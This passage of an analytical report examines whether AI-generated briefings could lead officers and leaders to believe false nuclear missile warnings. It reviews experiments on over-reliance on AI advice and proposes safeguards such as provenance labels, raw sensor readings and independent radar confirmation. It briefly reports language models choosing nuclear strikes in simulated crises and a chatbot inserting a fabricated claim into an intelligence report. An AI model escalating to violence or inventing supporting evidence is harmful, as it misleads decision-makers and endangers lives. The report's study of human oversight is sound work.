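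That description is too strong. Without AI, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so even believing every wrong suggestion could not have lowered their score by much more than 11 points. A better argument for expertise is that the 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced doctors did.

Explanations also helped the doctors less than they helped the public. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best with only a prediction, and that the language model's text improved their accuracy less than any other kind of explanation. Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion also became more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with a written explanation. Officers who first learn of an alert from a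 generated briefing would be in the same position.

Zewe adds that the people who deferred most to the AI did worst without it. This fits the idea that skill at the task protected the West Point cadets, but it could equally mean that people who know they are bad at a task sensibly ask for help.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that explanations can help experts. In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step account of how the model had reached its diagnosis.

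Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. Neither the bare diagnosis nor the ranked list significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's diagnosis and reasoning were both wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI 30.4 per cent of the time with a step-by-step explanation and 30.6 per cent with a bare diagnosis, so the explanation did not make the mistake more convincing. With the ranked list, they gave the AI's wrong first choice 80 per cent of the time.

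The step-by-step explanation's advantage came partly from better advice. GPT-4 got 80 per cent of the cases right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75 per cent for the bare diagnosis and 65 per cent for the first choice on the ranked list. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step explanation no longer had a significant advantage. The figures for wrong diagnoses also come from only a handful of cases, which differed between formats. Still, the ranked list seems to have discouraged second thoughts, although it ought to encourage them because it mirrors the way doctors normally consider several possible diagnoses.

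### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A radiologist can compare a step-by-step explanation with the scan, but citations point to evidence outside the case. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations on 46 doctors from 21 countries working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from textbooks and clinical guidelines. The doctors rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answers.

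With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported the AI:

| Situation | No passage seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
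| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The doctors were good at resisting a wrong answer when the evidence for it looked weak, but when the evidence looked strong, they gave up a correct answer about two times in three. The passages were real and the doctors had just examined them, so checking that the source existed would not have helped, though it would have exposed the chatbots' false claims about the graves at Minab.

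Chanda and colleagues blame the citations for making wrong answers look well founded. That is plausible but unproven, because the doctors decided which passages were supportive after seeing the AI's answer, and doctors already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages more generously. Some questions may also have been ambiguous, so that the wrong answer had some merit. The 35 per cent figure is rough, because the group with apparently supported wrong answers contained only 23 decisions.

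The results also give an estimate of how strongly a supportive passage indicated that the AI's answer was right. Three doctors rated the passages for each of 192 questions. By majority vote, at least one passage supported the AI's answer for about 85 per cent of its right answers and 46 per cent of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The absence of any supportive passage was more informative, with a ratio of about 0.27. A doctor should therefore have become much more suspicious of an answer when no passage supported it, but only slightly more confident when one did.

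A missile warning officer would have even more trouble checking a citation. The dermatologists could use their knowledge of skin disease, and they had the whole passage in front of them. Experience with missile launches would help an officer judge whether the satellite's readings make sense, but not whether a cited intercept is real or whether the model has interpreted it correctly.

### Cybersecurity analysts and other operators

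Of these professions, the cybersecurity analyst's is most like the warning officer's. Analysts work in security operations centres, where software monitors an organisation's computers and raises alerts about possible attacks. Many alerts are false, and *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) describes how analysts spend so much time checking them that they risk missing real attacks. Some centres now use language models to explain or sort alerts. The paper surveys practitioners' opinions of such tools, and over-reliance is one of their main concerns.

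A search found no experiments that gave security analysts generated explanations of true and false alerts. The nearest evidence is an observational field study mentioned in a 2026 research survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. The study collected 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 over ten months. A log of questions cannot show how often analysts believe a mistake, because measuring that requires a test with known right and wrong answers.

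The same survey covers LogPrompt, a tool that uses a language model to find and explain unusual events in computer logs. Six experts rated how easy its explanations were to interpret, giving average scores between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5. Its best score for detecting unusual events as they happened was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts were not judging whether the alerts were true, so their ratings do not show that the explanations fooled them. But an organisation that chose a tool because its analysts found the explanations clear could end up with one that raises many false alarms.

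None of these experiments involved emergency dispatchers, intelligence analysts or control-room operators. The medical trials are only a partial substitute, because the AI systems in them were right at least half the time, and usually much more often. Warning officers know that nearly all their alerts are false. That knowledge may protect them better than medical training protects doctors, unless a briefing persuades them that a particular alert is real.

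Checkers can also miss problems that the machine misses. The West Point experiment could not test for this, because participants could correct an answer only after an adviser had given advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in aviation and monitoring jobs have overlooked problems when an automated system failed to flag them.

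## Whether generated evidence could turn a false missile warning into an attack

Several writers on nuclear policy fear that AI could help turn a false alarm into a war by giving leaders convincing reasons to believe it. As a chain of premises, the argument is:

1. Warning systems will sometimes raise false alarms.
2. Generative tools will stand between the sensors and the leaders who decide.
3. These tools will sometimes add false support to a false alarm.
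4. The false support will make officers and leaders more likely to believe the alarm.
5. Nobody will test it against independent evidence in time.
6. Leaders who believe the alarm will order an attack.

Each premise takes the earlier ones for granted, so a single weak premise weakens the whole argument. Different authors defend different parts of it.

### The authors on each side

The broadest version of this argument comes from Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on security policy. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that today's AI could cause a nuclear war by sending leaders warnings, images and reports faster than anyone can digest them, even if it never launched a weapon or recommended a strike.

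They think even accurate information can do damage. They imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes this as a possible sign of preparations. Lin's own article of March 2026 is closer to the six premises. In the extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), he describes synthetic content shaping early assessments of a crisis. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, does see benefits in using AI to maintain military equipment and plan operations.

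Erin Dumbacher is more concerned about deepfakes. In a Foreign Affairs article, *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), she imagines one that convinces a leader that an enemy's first strike has begun, and an AI intelligence platform that falsely reports a mobilisation or a dirty bomb (ordinary explosives that spread radioactive material). Her real examples are a 2022 deepfake of Ukraine's president telling his people to lay down their arms and a 2023 one of Vladimir Putin announcing full mobilisation. These mainly targeted the public, and a leader with an intelligence service should be harder to deceive. But Dumbacher points out that President Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes, and warns that misleading a president for a few minutes could be catastrophic.

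Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, partly disagrees in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He argues that no government will let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, because no leader would give up the most important decision of their life, and that leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. But he thinks AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misperception and weapons that leave less time to decide.

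Much of the research Singer criticises concerns models that make the decisions themselves. In a study by King's College London, for example, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. This is weak evidence about whether a person would believe a false briefing.

### What the rules on human control cover

The United States has promised several times to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Its 2022 National Defense Strategy said that a human would remain "in the loop" for any decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In late 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for human involvement, according to Singer. In 2025 a senior official told Politico that the Trump administration supports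 human control over nuclear weapons, as Futurism reports. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the agreement between Biden and Xi to all nuclear-armed states.

These commitments concern only the decision to launch, so a president who personally orders a strike after reading about a fabricated intercept has complied with all of them. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration, discuss this gap in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The programme describes the agreement with China as only a starting point and notes that AI is beginning to appear in early warning.

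The Pentagon may not have detailed rules for those earlier stages. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks nuclear weapons. Wolfsthal said that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to bring AI into nuclear command and communications. Classified guidance could exist without his knowledge.

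### What AI does in missile warning

There is little public information about AI in American missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes systems that partly automate missile detection and tracking but leave human operators to interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.

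Northrop's software sorts objects by their measurements, and Agahi does not describe it as writing explanations. The Defense Innovation Unit's project is closer to what the argument requires, but its public description does not mention prose briefings for commanders. The premise that leaders will receive sensor information through generative tools is therefore a forecast.

There are good reasons for that forecast. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 promised leading models at every level of classification. Palantir already promotes a platform that uses language models to help commanders understand a situation. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University, says she has heard senior commanders ask for help drawing on war-game results during a crisis, according to Futurism.

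Singer replies that militaries want AI for fast conventional fighting, where targets move, but have little need for it in nuclear war, where planners choose most targets in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is fairly strong evidence about what China was openly trying to buy, but a military might not advertise its most sensitive projects.

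But a generative tool could influence a nuclear decision without being part of the nuclear command system. A president facing a missile warning would also want to know what the enemy had been doing that week, and would learn this from ordinary intelligence reports. In spring 2026, an analyst's chatbot reportedly introduced a false claim about a Chinese ship into one such report. A leader might also consult a model directly. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI could repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Singer is probably right that leaders would not knowingly defer to a machine, but they may not know that a machine wrote what they are reading.

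### Fewer false alarms, but more believable ones

The best objection to the premise that warning systems raise false alarms is that AI could make such alarms much rarer. Northrop's software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi adds that other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or recognise readings that suggest a broken sensor. A program that looked for equipment faults might have caught the random numbers of June 1980. AI may also help people interpret an enemy's movements. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analysts reportedly used such tools to clarify what was happening at Pakistani bases, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine activity for nuclear preparations.

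Fewer false alarms would be an improvement, but each remaining one would be harder to dismiss. In the earlier example, an alarm changed the odds of an attack from 1:100,000 to 1:100. If new software removes nine in ten false alarms and misses no attacks, the alarm's likelihood ratio rises from 1,000 to 10,000, and the probability of an attack after an alarm rises from about 1 per cent to 9. If a leader then gives a worthless briefing a likelihood ratio of 50, they will put the probability of an attack at 83 per cent, compared with 33 per cent under the old software.

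The software would probably still be worth having, because this would happen a tenth as often. But the false alarms that got through would tend to be the ones most like a missile in speed, shape and altitude, and officers would have had less practice at rejecting them.

### Where false support could come from

Generative models invent some facts in nearly every test, so a tool that regularly briefed leaders would probably do so sometimes. There are no public measurements of how often models do this when summarising missile alerts. Rates from tests on academic citations or medical questions are a poor guide, because engineers could restrict a warning tool much more tightly, for example by having it only copy sensor readings into a fixed form, which would leave little room for invention.

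Such a program could not tell a leader what the enemy intends, which is what the leader most wants to know. In 2025 Iran retaliated for American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar, and took care to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised this as restraint. A model could have written a plausible paragraph calling it either restraint or escalation, and no sensor reading would have shown which was right. Agahi also thinks that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a real threat.

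Testing the tool beforehand would be a limited safeguard because peacetime data differ from crisis data. Chatham House identifies this difference as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A model that seldom produces false information in peacetime might do so more often in a crisis, when its inputs are unlike anything in its tests and a false alarm would be most dangerous.

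People may also supply the false material deliberately. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes an article by Polina Sinovets on Russia's October 2022 disinformation campaign about a "dirty bomb". She argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation, and that the campaign risked war between Russia and NATO. No such war followed, so the case is better evidence that states spread false nuclear claims than that their enemies act on them.

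### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiments on headlines and conspiracy theories found that false text usually changes beliefs only modestly, but their participants were not responsible for any decision. An undergraduate thesis supervised by Steven Sloman and Reid Pauly studied conditions much closer to those of a nuclear alert. It placed 113 people in five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea and tested whether they would follow an AI system that the other evidence contradicted.

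In each crisis, participants read 25 warning indicators, some more worrying than others. They had 105 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment presented as the output of a language model further trained on military data, though the researcher had controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how well they and the AI were assessing the danger.

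In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

| Group | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had raised one obvious false alarm | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

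The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages and the total of 113. People with the reliable AI launched more than three times as often as people with no AI, a statistically significant difference. They also thought an attack was more likely. People who had seen the AI greatly overestimate the risk in one earlier crisis behaved almost exactly like people with no AI (p = 0.97).

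The experiment shows that a trusted machine can persuade some people to start a nuclear war in a game, despite contrary evidence in front of them. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The difference between the first two groups is only eight people, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for it runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of this was bias. The AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators, so it gave no new evidence to anyone who had weighed them all properly. But participants had only about four seconds per indicator, including the time needed to decide. Those who could not consider every indicator had some reason to rely on an assistant that had done well so far, although four crises are a short record for a decision about starting a war.

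Sixty-eight per cent of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and no participant was deciding about real weapons. The false warning was tested in only one crisis, so details peculiar to that crisis could have affected the result. No group received the same advice from a human, so people might have followed a general's estimate of 67 per cent just as readily. The AI also gave its estimate together with a recommendation to strike, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

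The experiment's biggest limitation on the question of generated evidence is that it did not vary how persuasive the evidence was. Everyone in the AI groups got the same kind of assessment in the fifth crisis, so the experiment did not compare the effect of the 67 per cent figure alone with its effect when accompanied by an invented intercept or a satellite photograph. The results show that a good record makes a machine's false warning more influential, but they cannot show whether fabricated support would make it more influential still.

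The thesis gives reasons to expect both less and more deference to the AI in a real crisis. Deference could be lower because real decision-makers would put more effort into the decision, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Training may also reduce deference, since West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as members of the public. Deference could be higher because real decision-makers would be under far more stress, would have thousands of indicators instead of 25, and might have had years of good experience with the system.

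*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may decrease as people learn more about AI and gain experience with it. That is plausible, but the thesis suggests that the effect depends on the kind of experience. People became more trusting after four successes and more careful after a single glaring failure. A warning tool that almost never failed would give its users little experience of failure unless their trainers simulated it. The experiment also does not show that the more careful group judged the AI better. That group might have ignored a correct warning too, and the test could not rule this out because it included no real attack in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading.

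Two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also responded to the same crises. With advice from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four of its ten. Neither launched without advice. Both models are now years out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest.

Other research has found that people can mistake a fluent answer for a good one. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* reports an experiment in which non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from genuine expertise. Unlike a warning officer, a president is usually not a specialist in missile launches, and will probably hear about the launch from somebody else's briefing.

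### Minutes to check

A false missile warning is unusually easy to check against independent evidence, since even a persuasive briefing cannot make a missile appear on a radar screen. In November 1979, built-in checks exposed a false warning of an attack in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review. Such checks are the best objection to the argument that generated evidence could turn a false warning into an attack, because they do not depend on anyone recognizing that the generated text is misleading.

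Shorter flight times could make verification weaker. Singer writes that nuclear commanders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and consider a response. Boost-glide weapons, which a rocket lifts before they glide and manoeuvre towards the target, could reduce this to less than ten minutes. Satellites can still detect the rocket's heat, but the weapon can avoid ground radar until it is much closer. Officers would therefore get the first warning at the usual time and the second, independent warning from radar much later.

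Leaders also judge badly when they are rushed. Singer notes that they tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days, and leaders had time to reject them. If an early briefing confidently described an attack, a leader could fix on it too, and there would be much less time for anyone to correct it.

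The AI's design could matter as much as the flight time. Officers in 1979 and 1980 could compare one sensor with another because they saw each sensor's readings separately. A tool that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment could save officers time, but it could also hide that the radar shows nothing. If the tool also displays the separate readings, this objection remains strong.

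People might also take time to question an AI even in a crisis. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. This is encouraging evidence against blind trust, but the written reasoning also gave them more to examine, and a few minutes of reading could use up much of the time available in a missile attack.

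Independent checks are much harder to find for nuclear threats other than missiles in flight. Radar cannot confirm that an enemy is planning a strike, that a commander has given an order or that a dirty bomb is on a ship. Slovic and Lin's example of moving launchers and Dumbacher's example of a false mobilisation are both hard to check in this way. Their arguments are therefore stronger for false reports of an enemy's intentions than for false reports of missiles in flight.

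### From belief to a launch

Even a leader who believes a false alarm need not attack. Soviet procedure in 1983 was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, so Petrov's superiors could have believed the alert without starting a war. A country can wait if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after a first strike. A leader who fears losing the weapons needed to retaliate, or the ability to give orders, has much more reason to act on a warning.

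Slovic and Lin offer evidence that people are willing to use nuclear weapons and that the framing of the options affects their choice. They describe a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and save American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent of respondents preferred it to the ground war, and 27.6 per cent still did when it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute this to psychic numbing, in which feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

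Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent. The larger strike apparently made the smaller one look moderate. The scenario presented all the casualty figures as facts, so more accurate information would not have prevented the effect. An AI tool that listed options for a president could have a similar influence without inventing anything.

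The survey is weaker evidence about a false missile warning. Participants chose whether to use nuclear weapons to end a conventional war against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks missiles are on the way knows that acting on a false warning would probably start the nuclear war they fear. The participants were also members of the public who had no responsibility for the outcome.

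Less drastic reactions are much easier to imagine. After false warnings, fighters took off in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines in 1980 although officers already doubted the warning. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that disinformation in a nuclear crisis can be dangerous even if it is not believed. Its example is the fake recording from May 2025 of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which spread faster than intelligence services could verify it. A government that is unsure might still disperse its missile launchers as a precaution.

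Those precautions can produce real evidence for the false alarm. The other side sees the launchers move and raises its own alert level, which appears to confirm the original warning. Unlike an invented intercept, this evidence would hold up if checked by satellite. But the process needs several rounds of action and response, and each gives the two governments a chance to talk. It would more likely take hours or days than the half-hour of a missile's flight.

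### Which premises the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that warning systems raise false alarms and that generative models sometimes invent facts, but no one has published how often models do so in missile warning. Generative tools will probably write some of what leaders read in a crisis, but the public record does not show that these tools already interpret missile alerts. In experiments, false explanations have sometimes raised belief in a false output, mostly among lay people.

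The remaining premises are conjecture. The claim that nobody will check a missile warning in time conflicts with the 1979 case, in which people did. It would become more plausible only if warning times shrank or software hid the readings from separate sensors. No government has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. That record is reassuring, but it covers only a few serious cases, none of which involved generated evidence.

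Small changes in these uncertain premises greatly change the risk. Suppose that there are 100 worrying false detections a year, roughly as many as led American officers to hold threat conferences around 1980, and that leaders receive AI-generated briefings on all of them. Suppose also that each of four steps has a 10 per cent chance, given that the previous ones have happened: the briefing falsely supports the warning, leaders believe it, they fail to check it, and they decide to attack. The chance of a mistaken attack is then about 1 in 100 a year, but it falls to about 1 in a million if each step has a 1 per cent chance. There is not enough evidence to tell which of these invented figures is closer to the truth.

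## Ways to keep the human check independent

The calculation multiplied the chances of four uncertain steps, so making leaders ten times less likely to skip the check would cut its estimate of the risk of a mistaken attack tenfold, whatever the other three chances were. Researchers, intelligence agencies and military writers have proposed several ways to strengthen that check. Most of the tests used students or members of the public, a few used doctors, and apparently none showed an AI-generated briefing to a missile warning officer.

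### Judging before reading the briefing

A checker can record a judgement from the sensor display before opening the briefing, so that the briefing cannot influence it. This also keeps the checker's opinion separate from the briefing's for whoever hears both next, such as a commander. If the checker reads the briefing first, the commander learns little from hearing that the checker agrees with it.

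The order does seem to matter. In the dermatology experiment, doctors deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own opinion. But people may still abandon an answer after recording it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 Americans answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance test, and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. They answered alone, read advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. About half the advice was bad. When ordinary bad advice contradicted someone's first answer to a logic question, they switched to it 56 per cent of the time.

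These people had little reason to trust their first answers, since only 36 per cent were right and guessing would have got 20 per cent right. An officer who has seen hundreds of false detections might stick to a first judgement more firmly. Bo and colleagues suspect that experiments exaggerate people's reliance on advice when they show it together with the question. But every group in their own study answered before seeing the advice, so they could not measure how much answering first helped.

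Writing down a number takes seconds, so delay is a smaller worry than stubbornness. An officer who has written "false alarm" at the start of a real attack may be slow to change that verdict when radar picks up the missiles. The officer would probably find it easier to revise a probability.

### Raw readings and sources beside the text

Showing the original readings and documents next to the briefing helps a checker catch invented facts and summaries that leave out a sensor that detected nothing. Strategic Air Command adopted a version of this after the false alarms of June 1980.

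Warren and colleagues found that when people could open the evidence behind an AI's verdict, they were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong. In early trial sessions without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, so the researchers set a five-minute limit and changed the question to make participants pay attention to the AI. But an organisation would want its checkers to behave as people did in those early sessions, relying on the documents instead of the AI.

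*Chat but Verify* describes an experiment in which an AI assistant gave 477 people misinformation. Using a feature for verifying the assistant's answers made the misinformation less credible to them. The experiment doesn't show whether such a feature also helps people accept true information.

Raw data take time to read, and a president may not know what an infrared reading means. Checking the raw data is therefore a better safeguard for the trained officer than for the leader, who would still depend on the officer to interpret them.

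### Reasons for and against

A generative tool can also argue both sides, which should make it harder for a checker to overlook an innocent explanation. Two-sided explanations gave promising results with exam answers, although the groups had only 25 people each. Palod and colleagues add that these explanations helped most when people doubted they could solve the problem themselves, while reasoning traces and their summaries helped most with familiar problems. That might favour giving a president a two-sided briefing and a specialist the full reasoning, but splitting such small groups further leaves very little data.

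The format's two arguments of equal length make an alert look as likely to be true as false, but the alarm in the worked example is false about 99 times in 100. The model can also invent facts for both sides. A short list of ordinary causes, such as sunlight, a test or a broken circuit, might be more useful if it described how each would look on the display. Nobody seems to have tested such a list.

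### Marking where each statement came from

If each sentence in a briefing were marked as a sensor reading, a statement from a document or the model's own inference, the checker would know which statements to look up. The report that officers received about the Chinese ship had no such marks.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, already requires something similar. Its directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to inform recipients, "such as through a watermark", when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Staff must be able to challenge and reject AI findings, and agencies must keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable. The directive was signed on 17 January 2025, and a technical amendment after President Trump's executive orders of 20 January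 kept these requirements.

The rule has several gaps. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons. The directive mostly exempts free public chatbots if staff use them unmodified and lawfully. It applies to intelligence agencies, so it may not have covered the report in the ship case, where the analyst worked for a special operations command. Its policy section does not require anyone to verify an AI-produced claim before acting on it.

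A slightly older standard, signed on 2 December 2024, requires more detail. Federal News Network reports that it sets out how agencies must cite open-source and commercial information, including AI services. According to MeriTalk, it also covers citing AI-generated reports. Pangea Research, which publishes guides to open-source intelligence, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. Analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed, because a different model version or prompt can produce a different answer. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should include the data's origin and any alterations. But the standard concerns public and commercial information, and the ship chatbot had also used secret intercepts.

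The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has its own notice. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the agency's director, Frank Whitworth, says the agency uses the notice to tell commanders and the president that no human has touched the product. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* describes it as a template for every such product. The disclosure is honest, but it covers the whole product and does not separate what a satellite recorded from what a model inferred. The ship report might not have qualified for the notice either, because an analyst had handled it.

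Knowing that AI wrote something may not reduce its influence much. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which a misleading AI-generated article affected people's reasoning whether they believed a human or an AI had written it. Marks on individual statements could work better by directing the checker to something they can verify, but no published experiment seems to have tested them.

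The software that copies the readings should add the provenance labels, because a model that invents an intercept can also label it as genuine. The labels also have to stay attached when the material is copied. Eurasia Review recommends that a fictional exercise event keep its provenance through every summary, export and retrieved record. If a generated report loses its provenance, the system should not automatically promote it to verified reporting. Secrecy limits what agencies can include in the labels, because naming a source may expose it.

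### Confirmation from a source the model did not use

The safeguards described so far help a checker judge the briefing, but an independent sensor lets the checker test the alert itself, no matter how persuasive the briefing is.

Suppose the radar in the worked example wrongly shows missiles in one of every 1,000 false alarms (another invented number). Radar tracks would raise the probability of an attack from about 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, and a blank screen would lower it to about 0.05 per cent. No other measure in this section could change a well-informed checker's estimate as much in either direction.

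If the briefing already includes the radar reading, the officer should combine the satellite and radar readings directly and give the briefing no further weight.

A strict rule against acting on an alert without radar confirmation would lead commanders to dismiss the one real attack in 20 that this radar misses, and more if the missiles stayed below the radar's horizon until late. Confirmation works better as strong evidence than as a requirement.

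After CNN's story about the Chinese ship, the Pentagon said it was committed to the "rigorous verification" of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). How much that protects anyone depends on whether officials look again at the intercepts or ask another chatbot, which should not count as verification.

### Practising on a convincing failure

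Training can let checkers see an AI fail before they handle real alerts. In the simulated crises with North Korea, people who had seen the AI raise one obvious false alarm launched about as rarely as people who had no AI.

Reading about failures seems to help less. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some high-school seniors read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1 per cent of the time, and the text did not reduce this. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes basing AI training on inoculation theory, the idea that weakened examples of misleading material prepare people to resist stronger ones. It reports no controlled test of such training.

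The AI's failure in the North Korea game was obvious, so a good exercise would also include a less obvious failure, with a fluent briefing, a believable intercept and a neat map. It would also need scenarios in which the attack is real and the briefing is correct, or trainees could score perfectly by rejecting everything. General lessons about AI also risk making trainees distrust accurate briefings. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of 897 Canadian adults by Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, found that information about generative AI made news less believable to participants.

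Eurasia Review suggests testing the whole organisation in a similar way during war games. Organisers would remove an exercise label, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a protected live system. They would record what the system blocked, what reached a human and how quickly people regained control.

Such exercises require convincing false attacks, which could reach live displays, as the test scenario did in November 1979. Eurasia Review also recommends giving training software limited permissions that expire, because an "exercise only" instruction does not physically stop the software from reaching a live system.

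### Warnings and disclaimers

Warnings are popular because they take almost no effort to add. Bo and colleagues compared a disclaimer, a fixed sentence reminding people to verify the information, with two more elaborate changes to the advice. One group saw highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. Another saw the model's argument without the answer and had to work it out.

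This table gives the results for the logic questions, only for cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. The d′ values were calculated from the published rates.

| Advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

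Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' main measure, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice (p = 0.04). The other two changes significantly reduced reliance on bad advice but may also have reduced reliance on good advice. The disclaimer result is encouraging but fragile, because it is based on only two questions and was one of many comparisons. With the jars, none of the three changes significantly improved the main measure, and leaving out the final calculation nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice.

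The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the disclaimer can't have worked by getting them to look things up. It may have made them think again. Participants' confidence was not much of a guide to whether they had been right to follow or reject the advice. On the logic questions, across all groups, it rose more when they chose wrongly than when they chose correctly.

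In a Boston University study reported by Scientific American, a warning led people to check the AI's summaries of sources more often, but not its mathematics. "Awareness alone isn't enough," wrote Chi B. Vu, a co-author, who thinks that competing pressures and trust in AI for certain tasks overrode the warning. People may assume that a computer will get arithmetic right. If warning officers assume this too, they might question a paragraph about the enemy's intentions but accept a miscalculated flight path.

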